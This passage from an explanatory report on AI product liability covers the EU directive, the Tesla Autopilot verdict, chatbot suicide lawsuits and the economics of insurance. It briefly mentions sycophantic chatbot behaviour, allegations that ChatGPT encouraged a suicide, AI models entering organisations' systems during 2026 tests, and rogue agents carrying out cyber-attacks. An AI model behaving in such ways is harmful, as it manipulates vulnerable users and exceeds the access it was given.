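- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. For example, liver damage would be typical if a chatbot advised someone to take too much paracetamol. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

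Poor record-keeping is therefore risky for the developer. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In most cases, the right expires ten years after the product's release. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has, so a pharmacy that deletes its logs after six months might avoid a presumption based on non-disclosure, but it would then have little evidence to rebut the other presumptions.

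### Updates, defences and excluded losses

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. If the developer retrains the chatbot in March and it starts confusing two medicines, the developer can't escape liability by showing that it was sound in January. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic could also lead to a claim if it caused medically recognised psychological damage.

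Manufacturers keep some other defences. They are not liable if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service, if the law required the feature that made it defective, or if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The last defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer's own ignorance is not enough. It would probably fail for a chatbot that makes errors only in one dialect, because somebody could have tried that dialect. The developer might then have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault.

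The father's mistake would probably not reduce the child's compensation. The directive allows a reduction when the injured person, or someone that person is responsible for, was at fault, and a four-year-old isn't responsible for her father. Carelessness by anyone else doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological damage | Yes |
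| Lost wages and care costs that result from an injury | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | As far as national law allows |
| Damage to private property, or to data not used for work | Yes |
| The defective product itself, or property used only for work | No |
| Money lost without injury, property damage or data loss | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone | No |
| Any loss to a company | No |

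A woman whom a hiring program wrongly rejects, or a customer whose AI agent buys the wrong shares, will have to rely on laws other than the directive. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. A company can't use a contract to avoid paying for injuries that the directive covers, but the directive doesn't stop it from doing so for purely financial losses.

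### Late national laws and the dispute over a second directive

A person generally can't sue a company under a directive until national law puts it into effect. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to do this. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 countries had draft laws. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, and the other five, including Spain and Greece, had made no public progress. Some countries will almost certainly be late.

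The national laws will also differ. Finland will not accept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

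In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for negligence claims. Claimants would still have had to prove negligence, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that the negligence led to the AI's output. This would have helped people whose losses the product rules leave out, such as victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

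On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everybody would expect the manufacturer to pay if one exploded, and wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

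The split does not completely follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

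Kokalari's argument has a weakness, because fines under the AI Act don't go to victims. The product directive also wouldn't help the organisations whose systems AI models entered during the 2026 tests, because it compensates only individuals and exempts products that are not yet on the market. These organisations could still sue for negligence under national law. Supporters of a new directive therefore need to show that national law is inadequate, for example because a hacked company can't get the developer's records.

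### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided the cost of a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

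Before the trial, the judge dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, according to the legal research service Midpage (2025). Claims of design defect and failure to warn remained. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

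In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) gives the compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's bill was therefore:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million = $42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

The jury imposed the $200 million on Tesla alone as punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the final sum (Fortune, 2025).

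McGee's share was $86.43 million, but he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the plaintiffs can't collect his share from Tesla. Under the EU directive, a driver's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes, so Tesla would have been liable for all $129 million. It would not have owed punitive damages, though, and European courts usually award far less for grief and pain.

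Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, 2026).

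Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the parties disagree about which figure to use. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which permits up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters would use only Tesla's share of the compensation, which permits up to $127.71 million. They also argue in their brief that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share.

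| Possible outcome of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court upholds everything | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| It caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| It limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| It removes punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
| It finds Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

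The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in 2025 on nearly identical facts. That decision is probably Tesla's best argument against the $200 million in punitive damages, but it doesn't affect the $42.57 million in compensatory damages. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Separately, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

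The percentages would be different for a driverless car or truck. Hanson Bridgett points out that there would be no driver to take two-thirds of the fault.

### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Several families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, over the deaths of relatives who used their chatbots. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026. News reports often don't distinguish between rulings, settlements and allegations, which prove very different things.

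| | What happened | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, including product claims | That the claims could go forward; at this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true |
| Settlement | Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others | Nothing about fault, and no rule for later cases |
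| Allegation | The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide; OpenAI denies responsibility | What the parents would have to prove |
| Allegation | On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides | What Florida would have to prove |

Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Attorney General James Uthmeier, who is bringing that case, is the official who asked the court to erase the verdict against Tesla.

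Causation will be difficult to prove in all these cases, because suicide usually has several causes and a person in distress may turn to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its design. But the evidence is unusually detailed, since transcripts record what the chatbot wrote and when. Families could rarely establish this about a conversation with a person.

The companies may also lack a defence that has protected social media. Section 230 of a 1996 American law shields online services from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot's developer can't easily say that somebody else wrote the chatbot's answers. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, though appeal courts may still disagree. VandeHei and Allen write more cautiously that AI companies "likely" can't use it.

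### Companies that blame the machine

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused. In 2024 the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

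California has written a similar principle into law. Since 1 January 2026, a statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make anyone strictly liable. The injured person still has to prove their claim, and the invented pharmacy could still argue that it took reasonable care, that the dose did not cause the injury or that somebody else was partly at fault.

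In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear with its search results. The court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the facts themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, and it called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Search engines have traditionally escaped liability because they point to other people's pages, but these summaries are new text. The case was about false information, and another court might treat a physical injury differently. Even so, the invented pharmacy shouldn't assume that a line telling customers to read the leaflet will protect it from liability.

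Schneier calculates that if Google's search summaries are wrong 10% of the time, Google produces 16,000 wrong ones a second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower. Most errors do no harm, but at this volume even a tiny share of harmful ones could lead to many lawsuits.

In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators proposed making both makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyber-attacks by rogue AI agents. An earlier bill, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective products. Criminal liability goes further because insurance generally can't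 cover a prison sentence or a criminal fine. But it normally requires proof of intent or recklessness, which would be hard to find in an accident like a misunderstanding about an internet connection.

### Strict liability or negligence?

Economists compare these rules by asking what each would lead a company to do. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The pharmacy's second check would cost £100,000 a year and prevent deaths valued at £60,000, so the pharmacy wouldn't be negligent under Hand's test if it omitted the check.

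Under strict liability the pharmacy would pay an average of £60,000 a year in compensation, but it still wouldn't buy the check, because the compensation is cheaper. In this simple case both rules lead to the same safeguards, and they differ only in whether the patients or the pharmacy bears the loss.

Negligence and strict liability differ more when the pharmacy decides whether to offer the chatbot at all. Suppose the chatbot earns £50,000 a year. Under negligence, a careful pharmacy would keep it, because patients bear the £60,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the pharmacy would pay for that harm and lose £10,000 a year, so it would withdraw the chatbot or limit it to safer medicines.

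This could also be a mistake. If the chatbot prevents £200,000 of harm a year among people who would otherwise have guessed a dose, patients are better off with it. But the pharmacy pays for the injuries the chatbot causes and receives nothing for those it prevents, unless it can charge customers for the benefit. In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related argument, calling the Tesla verdict an "innovation tax". A carmaker gets sued over crashes in which its driver-assistance feature failed, but it can avoid those lawsuits by leaving the feature out. The argument is reasonable, but the brief doesn't measure how many useful features the verdict will keep off the market.

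Schneier describes the opposite distortion. If a company is liable for a human adviser's mistakes but not for a chatbot's, it has a reason to replace the adviser even when the chatbot is worse. A fair rule would charge the pharmacy the same for a wrong dose whether a person or an AI gave it, which would also lead the pharmacy to use whichever causes less harm for the money.

Negligence also has the problem that courts can judge only the care they can see. They can count a developer's tests, but they can't easily tell whether the developer should have spent another month searching for hazards or hired a more experienced analyst. The developer therefore gains little from this extra work under negligence, whereas under strict liability it pays less whenever fewer people get hurt, however it achieved this. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, adds that if reasonable care can't remove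 the danger from AI agents, companies must ask whether negligence is an adequate framework for the harm that remains.

Strict liability can work worse than negligence when the developer can't pay. Suppose a small developer has assets of £5 million and a 1% chance each year of causing £200 million of harm. A precaution costing £30,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing £1 million of expected harm a year.

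| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving from a £30,000 precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | £50,000 | £25,000 | £25,000, so the developer doesn't buy it |
| Negligence | £50,000 | None, because it took reasonable care | £50,000, so the developer buys it |

The developer can lose at most £5 million, so under either rule it ignores most of the harm it might cause. Negligence gives it a stronger incentive because taking the precaution removes its liability. This works only if the court can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Under negligence, the victims get nothing if the developer was careful, and under either rule they recover at most £5 million of the £200 million in harm.

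The EU directive allows, but doesn't require, countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by products whose makers are insolvent. Joint liability helps if another liable company can pay. Otherwise, a legislature could require developers to hold insurance before releasing a system, as most countries do for drivers.

Strict liability makes most sense for injuries caused by companies that can pay, particularly when outsiders can't judge how careful those companies were. It works well for small developers only if they are required to carry insurance. The EU has adopted strict liability for injuries but does not generally require insurance.

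### What insurers exclude

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and some have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. Verisk's clauses are optional, so one pharmacy may be covered for harm from its chatbot while another with the same chatbot is not. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies, including the exclusions, against the new EU rules, under which they can be liable for lost data and psychological injury.

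Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty model can injure the customers of many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they will exceed £20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every pharmacy uses the same model and one fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion about once a century. The average is still £10 million a year, but few insurers could survive a year with £1 billion in claims.

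An insurer can limit this exposure by capping the total it will pay out on any one model, or by covering pharmacies that use different models, though models from different companies share some errors. Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have used a company called Armilla to sell policies that pay out when a chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy gives the insurer a reason to examine the developer's tests before setting a price, and a developer with poor records may have to pay more or go without cover.
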